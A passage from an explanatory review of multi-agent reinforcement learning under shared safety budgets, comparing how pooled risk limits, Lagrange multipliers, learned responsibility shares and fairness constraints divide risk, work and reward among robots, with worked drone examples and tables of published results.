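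The researchers reasoned that a robot with a looser limit can change its policy more boldly and may take the lead, while a partner with a tighter limit is more careful. They therefore used Bayesian optimization to search for the best split. The program tries a value of c_a, records the team's performance, fits a statistical model to the recent results, and then tries the value with the highest expected improvement. Performance is a weighted sum of team reward minus team cost, with no term for how evenly the robots share the budget.

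Lei and colleagues compared the searched split with an equal one in their gate simulations, keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Split of the joint budget | Reached the destination | Collided | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searched | 100% | 0% | 18.3 s |
| Equal | 53.3% | 6.7% | 26.8 s |

The path was also much straighter with the searched split. In this case, the team was both faster and safer than with the equal split. But the researchers don't report which split the search found, so the gain can't be tied to a particular degree of inequality. The search also wasn't enough by itself. The method that reached the destination in only 7% of runs also used a searched split, but its two robots didn't have independent policies.

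*Who Bears the Burden?* instead keeps the budget undivided and learns each agent's responsibility share, the fraction of a common penalty assigned to that agent.

### The case for pooling

Pooling makes some missions possible that equal limits rule out, as in the rescue example. It can also earn the team more reward for the same total harm. To hold the drones to 6 units of harm in total with equal individual budgets, an engineer must set each budget at 2. The team then earns 18, compared with 30 under a pooled budget of 6. With diminishing returns the gap is smaller, 25.46 compared with 28.98. The best team reward under a pooled budget is never lower than under individual budgets with the same sum, because the pooled budget allows every plan that the individual budgets allow.

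With a shared budget, the engineer has to choose only one number for the whole group. Well-chosen individual budgets could in principle work as well, but the engineer would have to know each member's needs in advance, and a robot often finds out only on the way that its route is blocked.

The argument is strongest when the harm is common to the whole team. For example, if losing either aircraft lets the forest burn, it makes no difference to the people near the fire which aircraft is more likely to crash.

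### The case against it

When members share one risk budget, nothing protects the member whose risk is most useful. A racing driver who accepts danger at a corner also enjoys the safety of the straight, but in a team one member is in danger while another is safe.

Ono and Williams note that their cap also fits crewed missions, where the loss of any crew member counts as failure. If the two fire-fighting aircraft had pilots, the optimal plan would still meet the 0.1% cap, but the tanker's pilot would face 124 times the other pilot's risk. The cap would also allow a plan that swapped the two pilots' risks, because it limits only the total.

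Improving A's safety would not necessarily help A either. Suppose better rotors halve the risk of each of A's flights to 0.5, and A earns a reward of 5 on every flight. The pooled risk budget of 6 now allows twelve flights. A makes all of them, so its total risk is still 6 and the whole improvement goes toward extra reward for the team.

The imbalance is also harder to notice. With individual budgets, A had a multiplier of 2 and the others had zero, which showed that A was the member at its limit. A pooled budget has a single multiplier, which is the same for A with six flights as for C with none. Finding out who carries the risk therefore requires recording how much of the budget each member uses.

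Designers can change the division by counting some members' risk more heavily. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each robot has a value, and low-value robots accept risk when this helps high-value ones. In simulations, this shifted risk toward low-value robots while the team mapped about as much ground as before. A robot's value enters the formula twice, in its expected loss and in the weight on its interests, so doubling the value makes the robot's risk count four times as much. A low-value robot in a useful position would be worse off than in an ordinary pool.

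A personal ceiling inside the pool protects A more directly. The team keeps its pooled budget of 6, but no drone may take more than 4 units. With fixed earnings per flight, the plan goes back to 4-2-0, and the team's reward falls from 30 to 26. With diminishing returns, A takes 4 units, B 1.8 and C 0.2, and the reward falls only from 28.98 to 28.94. The loss is so small in the second case because, at the best split without the ceiling, the last bit of risk adds the same reward whichever drone takes it, so moving a little of it away from A barely changes the total.

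## How does the training method settle who holds back?

When agents learn by trial and error, nobody can calculate the right penalty on cost in advance, so most training methods find it by trial and error as well. The program lets the agents act for a while, measures their average cost Ĉ and compares it with the budget d. Then it updates the multiplier λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t+\beta(\hat C_t-d)\}$$

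The step size β determines how much the multiplier changes when a drone's average cost differs from its budget. Suppose drone A has a budget of 4, its multiplier starts at 0, and β is 0.5. If A's cost averages 6 over the first batch of flights, the multiplier rises to 1. A now loses 1 point of reward per unit of cost, which gives it a reason to fly less. If its cost then averages 5, the multiplier rises to 1.5, and if it next averages 3, the multiplier goes back down to 1. Ideally, A's cost settles near the budget, or the multiplier falls to zero if the cost stays below it.

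The multiplier rises only while the cost is above the budget, so agents trained this way usually exceed their limits for a while before they learn to stay within them. If several agents share one budget, the update depends only on their total cost. How much each agent holds back depends on how much reward it would lose by doing so and on accidents of training, such as which agent learns faster. In this section, "burden" means the reward that a member gives up to keep the team safe, not the risk it runs.

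### One agent at a time

Gu and colleagues proposed two training methods for their constrained Markov game, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which later researchers often use as baselines. Both give every agent its own multiplier and, in each round, train the agents one at a time in a random order. The first agent looks for a small change to its policy that raises the expected team reward and keeps its own estimated cost within its budget. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it.

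MACPO solves a small constrained problem at each of these updates. If the cost is over the limit, it takes a step aimed solely at reducing the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead adjusts the multipliers by a few steps (five in the experiments), which is simpler but can leave an agent over its limit early in training. Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots in which different agents controlled different body parts. Both brought the cost to about zero, even when the starting policies were unsafe.

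Gu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the procedure, the team reward never falls from one round to the next and every agent stays within its budget throughout. The proof doesn't determine which agents use their full budgets and which have slack. Suppose the three drones start with no flights, and each in turn takes as many as help the team. If C goes first, it takes four slots, B takes the other two, and A gets none, so the team earns 10. A can't add a flight because the slots are full, and B or C would lower the team's reward by giving one up. The reward has never fallen and every agent has stayed within its budget, but the best plan, 4-2-0, would earn 26.

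Small steps and a new random order each round make such an extreme result unlikely. But a more gradual version could also stop at 2-2-2, because no drone can improve that plan by itself.

### One multiplier each, or one for the team

Aydeniz and colleagues compared individual multipliers with a single team multiplier. Their main test used 6, 8 or 10 simulated rovers exploring an area. A point of interest counted only if three or four rovers observed it at the same time, and every collision counted against the team's collision budget. In the individual version, each rover got an equal share of that budget.

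With more rovers, the team multiplier led to a higher reward. The results were closer in three smaller games, where three agents faced an opponent that was also learning. The team version learned faster in one game, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

These results favour team budgets for large groups that have to work closely together, but they don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. The team version also pooled the budget and estimated future cost from all the rovers' observations, while the individual version used only local information. Aydeniz and colleagues report team averages, so it isn't clear whether some rovers did most of the holding back.

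A team multiplier has its own weakness because it gives every agent the same penalty, whatever that agent did. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three robots pushing a load toward an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. An equal penalty leads all three to change course, and they can deadlock.

### Dividing the penalty into shares

*Who Bears the Burden?* divides the penalty of a shared budget by responsibility shares, written ρ_i, which are never negative and add up to 1. With N agents and one multiplier λ, agent i loses

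$$N\lambda\rho_i$$

points of reward for each unit of the team's cost. If the multiplier is 2 and three agents have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their penalties are 3, 1.8 and 1.2 per unit. The average is still 2, and with equal shares each agent would face exactly 2. The multiplier goes on reacting to the total cost, so it controls how much the agents hold back together while the shares influence who does it.

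Each agent in this work has its own reward rather than a team reward. The method, called LiRA, looks for the shares that give the highest welfare, which is a weighted sum of those rewards. It pauses training, makes several copies of the agents, trains each copy for a few more updates under the current shares, and measures the resulting welfare. It uses the differences between copies to estimate which change in the shares would raise welfare. It then discards the copies, changes the shares a little and resumes the real training. The main building experiment used 16 trial updates for every 10 real ones.

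### Same cost, different welfare

A small game from the paper's appendix, with figures filled in, shows what effect the shares can have. Two agents each choose a number. Each prefers 3 and loses half the square of its number's distance from 3. The shared cost is half the square of the two numbers' sum, and the budget is 2, so the numbers can add up to at most 2. The agents want a total of 6, so together they must give up 4.

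Once the numbers add up to 2, neither agent can get closer to 3 without breaking the limit. This is true of 1 and 1, 0 and 2, and any other pair that adds up to 2 with neither number above 3. Each of these pairs is a generalized Nash equilibrium, a situation in which each agent's allowed actions depend on what the others do, and no agent can do better by changing only its own action. The budget alone doesn't determine which pair the agents reach.

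J. B. Rosen showed in 1965 that fixing the ratios between the agents' penalties selects a single equilibrium, which he called normalized. The responsibility shares are a way of setting those ratios. In this game, agent i stops where the gain from moving closer to 3 equals its penalty:

$$3-u_i = 2\lambda\rho_i\,(u_1+u_2).$$

Since the numbers add up to 2, adding the two equations gives 4 = 4λ, so the multiplier is 1 and each agent chooses 3 − 4ρ_i. Now suppose welfare counts agent 1's losses once and agent 2's losses three times.

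| Shares | Numbers chosen | Losses | Shared cost | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 | −8 |
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 0 and 2 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 2 | −6 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 4.5 | 2 | −14 |

The best shares are 3/4 for agent 1 and 1/4 for agent 2, in inverse proportion to their weights. Compared with equal shares, they raise weighted welfare from −8 to −6 at the same cost, but only because someone has decided that agent 2 counts three times as much as agent 1. If both agents counted equally, the same change would lower total welfare from −4 to −5.

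The paper's first theorem generalizes this. Under its assumptions, each set of positive shares leads to exactly one normalized equilibrium, and a small change in the shares moves that equilibrium smoothly. Every limit that binds continues to bind at the same cost, while welfare can change. Three of the assumptions do most of the work:

- Each agent's reward has diminishing returns in its own policy, and the shared costs are convex, so that averaging two policies never costs more than the average of their costs.
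- The agents' incentives are "strongly monotone", which roughly means that each agent's own choice affects its marginal reward more than the others' choices do. This rules out a second equilibrium.
- The same limits stay binding as the shares change.

Neural networks violate these conditions, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem also doesn't tell a designer which way to move the shares.

Unequal shares can help even when welfare counts everyone equally, if the agents' actions affect each other's rewards. In a second game from the appendix, two agents share two limits. Agent 1's actions under the first limit hurt agent 2, and agent 2's actions under the second hurt agent 1. The best division gives agent 1 three quarters of the responsibility for the first limit and agent 2 three quarters for the second. Each agent's reward rises from −0.25 with equal shares to about −0.19, so neither has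 to sacrifice reward for the other.

If neither reason applies, the shares cannot improve the plan under the theorem's assumptions. The same is true for a team with a single reward, such as the three drones, where giving every member the same penalty for risk already leads to the best plan.

### Four tasks

The researchers compared learned shares with equal shares and with a separate multiplier for each agent. In every task, welfare was the plain sum of the agents' rewards. The figures after the ± signs show the spread between training runs, with six runs for driving and three for each of the other tasks.

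| Task | Measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | Learned shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling, 3 buildings | Welfare (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| | Electricity above the grid cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| Inventory, 400 products | Welfare (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
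| | Rejected orders, first link (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
| | Rejected orders, second link (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvesting, 7 agents | Welfare | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| | Shared cost | 68 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| Driving, 4 cars | Welfare | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
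| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

Learned shares had the highest average welfare in all four tasks. But in each task, the gain over equal shares was smaller than the spread between the equal-shares runs. With that much variation, three runs are too few to show much, though the gains are all in the same direction.

In the inventory task, all three methods exceeded the first limit, and learned shares reduced the excess only from about 6% to 5%. In the cooling task, the average with learned shares was just within the budget, but with a spread of 7.48 kWh, at least one of the three runs must have exceeded it. The same is true of equal shares.

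The harvesting result is hard to attribute to the shares. The agents used only about half of their budget, so the multiplier should have fallen to zero, leaving no penalty to divide. The difference must come from early in training, before the multiplier had fallen, or from chance.

Separate multipliers made no difference in the cooling task. The three multipliers started out equal and all reacted to the same district total, so they stayed equal. An agent's multiplier can differ from the others only if it depends on something specific to that agent.

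LiRA is also sensitive to its settings. The researchers tried six variations on the cooling setup, changing the number of copies, how far ahead they trained, or how fast the shares moved. All six went over the grid budget on average, and three produced lower welfare than equal shares did.

### Three buildings

The researchers report results for each building in one of the cooling runs. The episode lasts 719 steps, and each building's reward depends on how close its temperature stays to a comfortable level. The table shows changes relative to equal shares of 0.333.

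| | Problem under equal shares | Learned share | Change in electricity | Change in comfort reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building 1 | Too cold for 314 steps | 0.395 | −37.6 kWh | +4,430 |
| Building 2 | Too cold for 232 steps | 0.387 | −32.7 kWh | +480 |
| Building 3 | Too warm for 318 steps | 0.218 | −18.9 kWh | −30 |

Buildings 1 and 2 got larger shares, cooled less, and became more comfortable. Building 1 gained most because it had been much too cold. Building 3 also cooled less, despite its smaller share. It was already too warm much of the time, and its comfort fell slightly. Across the district, electricity use above the cap fell from 25.42 to 23.78 kWh.

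A large share of responsibility does not necessarily mean a large burden. The two buildings with the largest shares gained comfort, and the only building that lost comfort had the smallest share.

The pattern also suggests that the theorem doesn't explain the gain. An agent that wastes electricity making its building uncomfortably cold is failing at its own task, and a fully trained one would stop without any penalty. Welfare counted the buildings equally, and each agent was rewarded for its own building's comfort, so neither of the two reasons for unequal shares seems to apply. More likely, the larger penalty happened to correct a mistake in two half-trained agents. That is useful in practice, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about how to divide a real sacrifice.

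### Charging the agent that affects the violation

Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, instead measures how strongly each agent's actions affect the violation and divides the penalty among the agents in proportion.

The method starts with a formal rule, such as "the load never comes too close to an obstacle", and records the worst violation so far in each episode. When a new violation exceeds it, the increase becomes a cost to divide. The program then calculates, for each agent, how much the safety margin over the whole episode would change if that agent had acted slightly differently at that moment. Suppose the violation gets worse by 0.06, and the effects of three agents are in the ratio 3:2:1. Their charges are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, which average 0.06. The multiplier still depends on the undivided cost.

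This calculation needs a simulator that the program can differentiate, or many extra simulated runs. It measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a robot steering the load away from the obstacle can get the same charge as one steering toward it, if a small change by either would matter equally. Zheng and colleagues name this as something to improve.

The tests used six training runs per task and compared SafeDiSTL with versions that penalized all agents equally. In the load-carrying task with one obstacle, the robots reached the goal without a violation 35.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the best version with equal penalties. With three obstacles, the rates were 3.5% and 0.6%. MACPO never reached the goal in this task. In a task where four agents had to stay in contact while they moved between obstacles, the rates were 43.9% and 12.0%.

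Traffic control gave the opposite result. Six districts sent cars through a shared centre, and the team had to keep the centre from overfilling. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as a team trained without a limit, while one version with equal charges completed 79% and kept the centre almost as clear. Perhaps a car adds to the crowding in much the same way whichever district it comes from, so there is less to gain from telling the districts apart.

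Because these teams have a single reward, equal penalties would already lead to the best plan under ideal conditions, so unequal penalties must help by making the problem easier to learn. Zheng and colleagues make the same point more technically, noting that penalties with the right total don't necessarily push the policies in the direction that the original cost would.

SafeDiSTL and LiRA also assign responsibility for different reasons. *Who Bears the Burden?* opens with two robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect a package. Both contribute to the risk of a collision, and either could prevent it by waiting. LiRA would give the empty robot the larger share of responsibility, because waiting sets its task back less. An allocation based on influence would ignore the package and might give the loaded robot the larger share, for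 example if its speed affected the safety margin more.

An owner is likely to accept "Your robot added most to the danger" more readily than "Your robot had the least to lose." The first is a complaint about what the robot did, and the owner can check it. The second is a reason to make the robot wait without finding fault with it, and it would apply at every corridor to a robot with low-value work. LiRA's shares are also the same in every situation, so a robot that is empty today and loaded tomorrow keeps its share, whereas SafeDiSTL recalculates the charges at each step.

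### When a multiplier is not a price

All these methods rely on the multiplier to enforce the limit. Its final value may not show how much more reward the team could earn if the limit were slightly looser, because strong duality can fail when members act independently, as with the two drones that tossed separate coins.

Chen and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as two guards and two doors. At every step each guard picks a door, and the team earns 1 if they pick the same one. Two safety rules require the guards to spend some time together at each door. With a discount factor of 1/2, the steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. The guards' weighted time together at each door must be at least 1/8.

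If the guards could see the same coin toss, they would always stand together and earn 2. But each has to choose independently, with the same probabilities at every step. The best they can do is pick one door with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. They are then together at the less popular door 1/16 of the time, which just meets the rule, and they earn 1.25.

No fixed multipliers lead to this solution, because whatever the penalties, the guards do best by staying together at one door, where they never miss each other. When Chen and colleagues trained the team with multipliers, the guards alternated between "both at the first door" and "both at the second", each of which breaks a rule. A method without multipliers, which repairs whichever rule is currently broken and otherwise improves the reward, came close to the best solution. But it failed in a second example that the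 multipliers solved at once, so it isn't generally better.

The rule for the less popular door is binding here, and making it slightly stricter would lower the team's reward by about 2 for each unit of tightening. Yet the multipliers that give the lowest ceiling on the reward are both zero, which is usually read to mean that neither rule reduces the team's reward.

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion, proving that strong duality holds for teams whose members each see only part of the situation. Their agents also randomize independently, so a shared coin toss can't explain the disagreement. But unlike Chen and colleagues' guards, these agents can remember the past and keep time. With a timetable, the guards could keep both rules and earn the full 2 by standing together at the first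 door on the fourth step, which has a weight of exactly 1/8, and at the second door on all other steps.

This accounts for only part of the conflict, because a timetable isn't always enough. If the discount factor is 0.1 instead, the first step has a weight of 1 and all later steps together have a weight of 0.111. That is less than 1/8, so each door needs some chance of having both guards on the first step. Guards who choose independently will then sometimes be at different doors, so they can earn at most about 0.90, compared with 1.11 if they shared a coin toss.

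This case meets all the conditions of Khan and Subramanian's theorem, so the theorem can't be right as stated. The proof wrongly treats the set of independent policies as convex, meaning that any mixture of two such policies is also in the set. A half-and-half mixture of "both at the first door" and "both at the second" isn't an independent policy, because the guards would have to choose together.

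The gap matters less for teams that can follow a common timetable over a long task. Software details can also make a multiplier an unreliable measure of how much reward a limit takes away. Zheng and colleagues cap the multiplier in SafeDiSTL, and in their version of MAPPO-Lagrangian the multipliers reset each time an agent updates its policy. A more reliable way to measure how much reward the team loses to A's limit is to loosen the limit slightly, train again and compare the rewards. This would take many runs if results varied between runs as much as they did in the four tasks.

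## How uneven are burdens in practice, and what does evening them out cost?

Experiments confirm that a team trained on one shared reward can divide work and reward very unevenly. Most of these experiments measure who does the work or earns the reward rather than who bears the risk. In this section, "burden" therefore means the work a member does or the reward it goes without, and does not include risk.

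### One pursuer makes the catches

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three simulated pursuers to catch an evader that always moves at speed 1.0 and heads for the widest gap between them. A catch earns 50 points. Over 125,000 training chases, the researchers slowed the pursuers from speed 1.2 to 0.4. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but when the pursuers are no faster than it, a straight chase fails and they have to work together.

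Pursuers that earned points only for their own catches did badly as soon as they lost their speed advantage. Pursuers that shared every reward still caught the evader when they moved at half its speed. They did this by specializing, with two of them herding the evader toward the third. In tests at speed 1.0, one pursuer made most of the catches, although all three were identical.

To measure the imbalance, Grupen and colleagues used the mutual information between a pursuer's identity Z and the rewards R:

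$$I(R;Z)=H(R)-H(R\mid Z).$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is how much learning the pursuers' identities reduces uncertainty about the rewards. Suppose R records only whether a randomly picked pursuer made the catch. If one of the three pursuers makes every catch, I(R;Z) is 0.92 bits. If they make 4, 2 and 0 of every six catches, it is 0.31 bits, and if each is equally likely to make the catch, it is 0. A team that never catches anything also scores 0, so the measure means little without the success rate.

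The researchers then gave all three pursuers the same policy, in a form that makes the joint policy equivariant, meaning that if two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions. Every possible chase then has an equally likely counterpart in which the two pursuers' rewards are swapped, so their expected rewards are equal. The proof requires that the pursuers are identical and that every way of assigning them to a given set of starting positions is equally likely.

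The equivariant pursuers spread the catches evenly, but their success rate collapsed below speed 0.9, much faster than the specialized team's. A softer version only applies an adjustable penalty when pursuers choose different headings. With penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.5, the team maintained its success rate at speeds as low as 0.7 but divided the catches slightly less evenly. In general, dividing the catches evenly barely reduced the success rate down to speed 0.8 but reduced it a lot at lower speeds.

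It isn't obvious that the herding pursuers lost anything, because every pursuer received the full team reward during training and making the catch brought no private benefit. The drop in success may also come more from training a single policy for everyone, which rules out dividing specialized roles by lot, than from evenness. Since the pursuers are identical, the team could keep its three specialized policies and draw lots before each chase to decide who uses which. It would catch the evader as often as before, and each pursuer would make a third of the catches on average.

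Drawing lots wouldn't help the three drones in the same way, because their flights earn different amounts. If the team drew lots to decide which drone flies four times, which flies twice and which stays on the ground, it would earn 18 on average, the same as if each drone flew twice.

### Server time

*Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) limits inequality in reward and enforces that limit with a multiplier, the same way other methods enforce a safety budget.

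In one test, four agents share a single server. The table shows averages over 100 runs for three existing training methods, with and without the limit. An agent's utility is roughly the fraction of time it has the server, so if the server were always in use and shared evenly, each agent's utility would be about 0.25.

| Training method | Server use | Lowest utility | Highest utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
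| COMA | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| COMA with limit | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| FEN with limit | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| WQMIX with limit | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

Under COMA, one agent had the server most of the time and another almost never got it. The limit moved some of that time to other agents and reduced total use by only 3 percentage points. But the division was still lopsided even in the best of these cases, FEN with the limit, where the most-served agent got ten times as much time as the least-served one. FEN is designed for fairness even without the limit. WQMIX was fairly even without the limit because its agents left the server idle most of the time. With the limit, they used it more than twice as much, and less evenly.

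The lowest and highest utilities are better evidence here than the inequality score that Nguyen and colleagues designed for the method. For each member i with outcome x_i, they take the distance from the team's mean x̄, less a tolerance τ:

$$e_i=\max\{0,\;|x_i-\bar x|-\tau\bar x\}.$$

The score is half the sum of the differences between each e_i and the average e, so it depends on whether some members are further from the mean than others. If four members receive 4, 4, 0 and 0, each is 2 away from the mean and the score is 0. With a tolerance of 0.25, moving one unit from a member with 4 to a member with 0 raises the score to 1, although the division is more equal. The paper states that such a transfer can never raise the score.

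### Work in a resuscitation team

Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, even out workload instead. Three simulated agents with different skills have to resuscitate a patient, which means fetching a board, placing it, giving chest compressions, fetching a breathing mask and giving rescue breaths, in that order. An agent's workload w_i is the number of tasks it completes, whatever effort each one takes. The measure of evenness is Jain's index:

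$$F=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Jain's fairness index is 1 when all n members do the same amount and 1/n when one member does everything. Six drone flights divided 4-2-0 among three members would score 36/(3 × 20) = 0.6.

Without a fairness term, the index averaged 0.33, the lowest value possible for three agents, so one agent must have done nearly all the counted work. The team succeeded in 83% of episodes. Fixed penalties on imbalance raised the index to 0.43 and 0.47. When Ekpo and colleagues required an index of at least 0.85 and used a multiplier to enforce this, the average rose to 0.93 and the team succeeded in 86% of episodes. Evening out the work apparently didn't lower the team's success rate, though with five runs per method, small differences could be due to chance.

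The results for looser targets are inconsistent. The paper reports that 99% of test episodes met a target of 0.75, which would put the average index at 0.74 or higher, but the reported average is 0.67.

### Patients and berry pickers

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Fair-PPO, a method that compares groups rather than individuals. It adds a penalty for the gap between two groups' average rewards. One part of the penalty uses rewards already received, and the other uses the future rewards that the program predicts.

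The first test is a game in which agents collect berries, and half of them can move only every second turn. Training with the penalty narrowed the gap between fast and slow agents but usually lowered the average reward. The fairest teams spent much more of their time ripening bushes, which helps whoever comes past next, while the least fair teams ate more.

The second test is a simulated hospital where 300 patients arrive each day. Three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. The two groups are patients with and without a mobility impairment, so the method evens out results for people outside the team rather than burdens among the agents.

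| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between patient groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO (no fairness term) | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO (lowest gap listed) | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

Fair-PPO narrowed the gap by 22%, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. SOTO, an older fairness method, left a larger gap but treated three and a half times as many. Treating fewer people can narrow a gap by itself, since a hospital that treated nobody would have no gap. La Malfa and colleagues call the Fair-PPO result the fairest, but impaired patients may well have been better off under SOTO. We would need the treatment rate for each group to know whether they were.

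### The missing figures on risk

These experiments are good evidence that a shared reward can produce specialists and monopolies, but they provide little evidence about how safety risk is divided. A pursuer that makes all the catches might run more or less risk than its teammates, depending on whether catching or herding is more dangerous.

Published results from experiments with safety budgets also often omit each robot's share of both the risk and the budget for it, as they do for the rovers, the ten navigating robots and the pair at the gate. *Who Bears the Burden?* gives figures for each building, but they measure electricity use, not danger. The tanker's 99.2% share of the risk results from a weight that Ono and Williams chose. The claim that learning teams concentrate physical risk on a few members therefore rests mostly on the mathematics and on analogy with how reward and work are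 divided.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with little extra work, because methods with individual budgets already measure each agent's safety cost during training. They would need to report the lowest and highest cost within each run, since averaging each agent's cost over many runs can hide unevenness. If a different pursuer becomes the catcher each time a team is trained, for example, the averages will look even although the costs are uneven in every team.

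### Solar panels at the end of the line

Limits can also restrict some members more than others for purely physical reasons. Homes with rooftop solar panels on the same street usually feed their surplus power into one low-voltage line. This raises the voltage, most of all at the end farthest from the transformer. Each home's inverter, the device that feeds its power into the line, cuts back when the voltage at its own connection gets too high. The last home's inverter cuts back first, partly because of the power its neighbours feed in.

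A simplified line shows the size of the effect. Three homes stand at equal distances along it, and each could export 1 unit. Every unit raises the voltage by one step for each stretch of line it passes through on its way to the transformer. The rise at the last home is then

$$x_1+2x_2+3x_3,$$

where x_1 is the export of the home nearest the transformer. Full exports would give a rise of 6. If the limit is 4, the last inverter cuts back to a third of a unit and the other two homes export everything. The last home loses two thirds of its surplus and its neighbours lose nothing, though all three have the same panels and the same voltage limit.

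This plan also has the highest total, 2.33 units, because power from the last home uses up the most voltage. Cutting every home's power equally would leave each with two thirds of a unit and the street with 2 units, 14% less. Real streets differ in cables, inverter settings and household demand, so the loss at any particular house has to be measured.

### The price of fairness

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced a standard way to express such losses in 2011. Their price of fairness is the fraction of the highest possible total that a group gives up by following a fair rule:

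$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{highest total}-\text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{highest total}}.$$

With the three drones, the highest total is 26 and two flights each earn 18, so the price is 8/26, or about 31%.

Bertsimas and colleagues studied two rules. Max-min fairness measures what each member gets as a fraction of its own maximum, then raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Proportional fairness picks the division from which no change can produce percentage gains that total more than the percentage losses. They derived upper bounds on the price of fairness under each rule, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) tightened those bounds.

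The bounds hold under certain conditions. Each member has its own benefit, the total is the sum of those benefits, and any mixture of two possible divisions is also possible. If, in addition, every member could get the same maximum benefit when the others' interests didn't count, the price for n members is at most

$$1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\;\text{(proportional)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\;\text{(max-min)}.$$

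The max-min bound is exact because, for every n, some case reaches it. The proportional bound is exact only when n is a square number. For three members, it gives 17.9%, while the true worst case is 16.7%. The table uses the exact values.

| Members | Proportional, equal maxima | Max-min, equal maxima | Either rule, any maxima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 11.1% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 25% | 66.7% |
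| 10 | 46.7% | 66.9% | 90% |

For three members, a single example reaches both worst cases. Suppose the first two members each need half of a shared resource to be fully satisfied, while the third needs all of it. The highest possible total benefit is 2, with individual benefits of 1, 1 and 0. Proportional fairness gives 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, for a total of 1.67. Max-min fairness gives everyone 1/2, for a total of 1.5. The loss under max-min fairness is large because the third member receives half of the resource but gets only half as much benefit from each unit as the others do.

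Evening out burdens loses less in most cases than in the worst one. On the solar line, proportional fairness would let the homes export 1, 0.75 and 0.5 units, which loses 3.6% of the total. Max-min fairness loses 14%, the same as the equal cut.

The drones lose 31%, more than the table's worst case of 25% for three members with equal maxima, because their maxima differ. In four flights, A could earn 20, B 12 and C 4. If each drone's benefit is what its own flights earn, both rules choose two flights each, because that gives every drone half of its maximum. For these maxima, the formulas in *Tight Bounds* give a worst-case loss of about 40% for proportional fairness and 45% for max-min fairness. The table's last column gives the limit as one member's maximum becomes far larger than everyone else's. A fair rule may then hold that member to 1/n of its maximum, and the others contribute too little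 to make up for it.

### How far to go

Evening out burdens loses almost no reward when members can replace one another. If all three drones earned 3 per flight, an even split would lose nothing. Diminishing returns also reduce the loss. With the pooled budget of 6, an even split then loses 12% of the team's reward, and just capping A at 4 units loses about 0.1%. The pursuers could even out their burdens while they were fast enough to catch the evader without elaborate teamwork.

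A team can also go part of the way. These are some of the options in the original drone example, with individual budgets of 4:

| Flights (A-B-C) | Jain's index | Team reward | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-2-0 | 0.60 | 26 | – |
| 3-3-0 | 0.67 | 24 | 8% |
| 4-1-1 | 0.67 | 24 | 8% |
| 3-2-1 | 0.86 | 22 | 15% |
| 2-2-2 | 1.00 | 18 | 31% |

Going from 3-2-1 to a perfectly even split loses as much value as all the earlier steps combined, because it replaces one of A's flights, worth 5, with one of C's, worth 1. The 3-2-1 split would already meet a target of 0.85 for the index, so that last step wouldn't be needed.

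The two middle rows have the same index and the same reward, but they divide the risk differently. A runs less risk than before under 3-3-0, but the same risk under 4-1-1, where B passes one of its flights to C. Someone who sets a target for the index to protect A could get either plan.

At the other extreme, an even division can make the task impossible. Parimi and Williams's ten robots never completed their hardest missions with fixed equal risk budgets, which amounts to a 100% loss of benefit. The bounds don't cover this case because they apply to benefits that each member receives separately, whereas here the whole team's result is zero if even one robot has no route within its risk budget.

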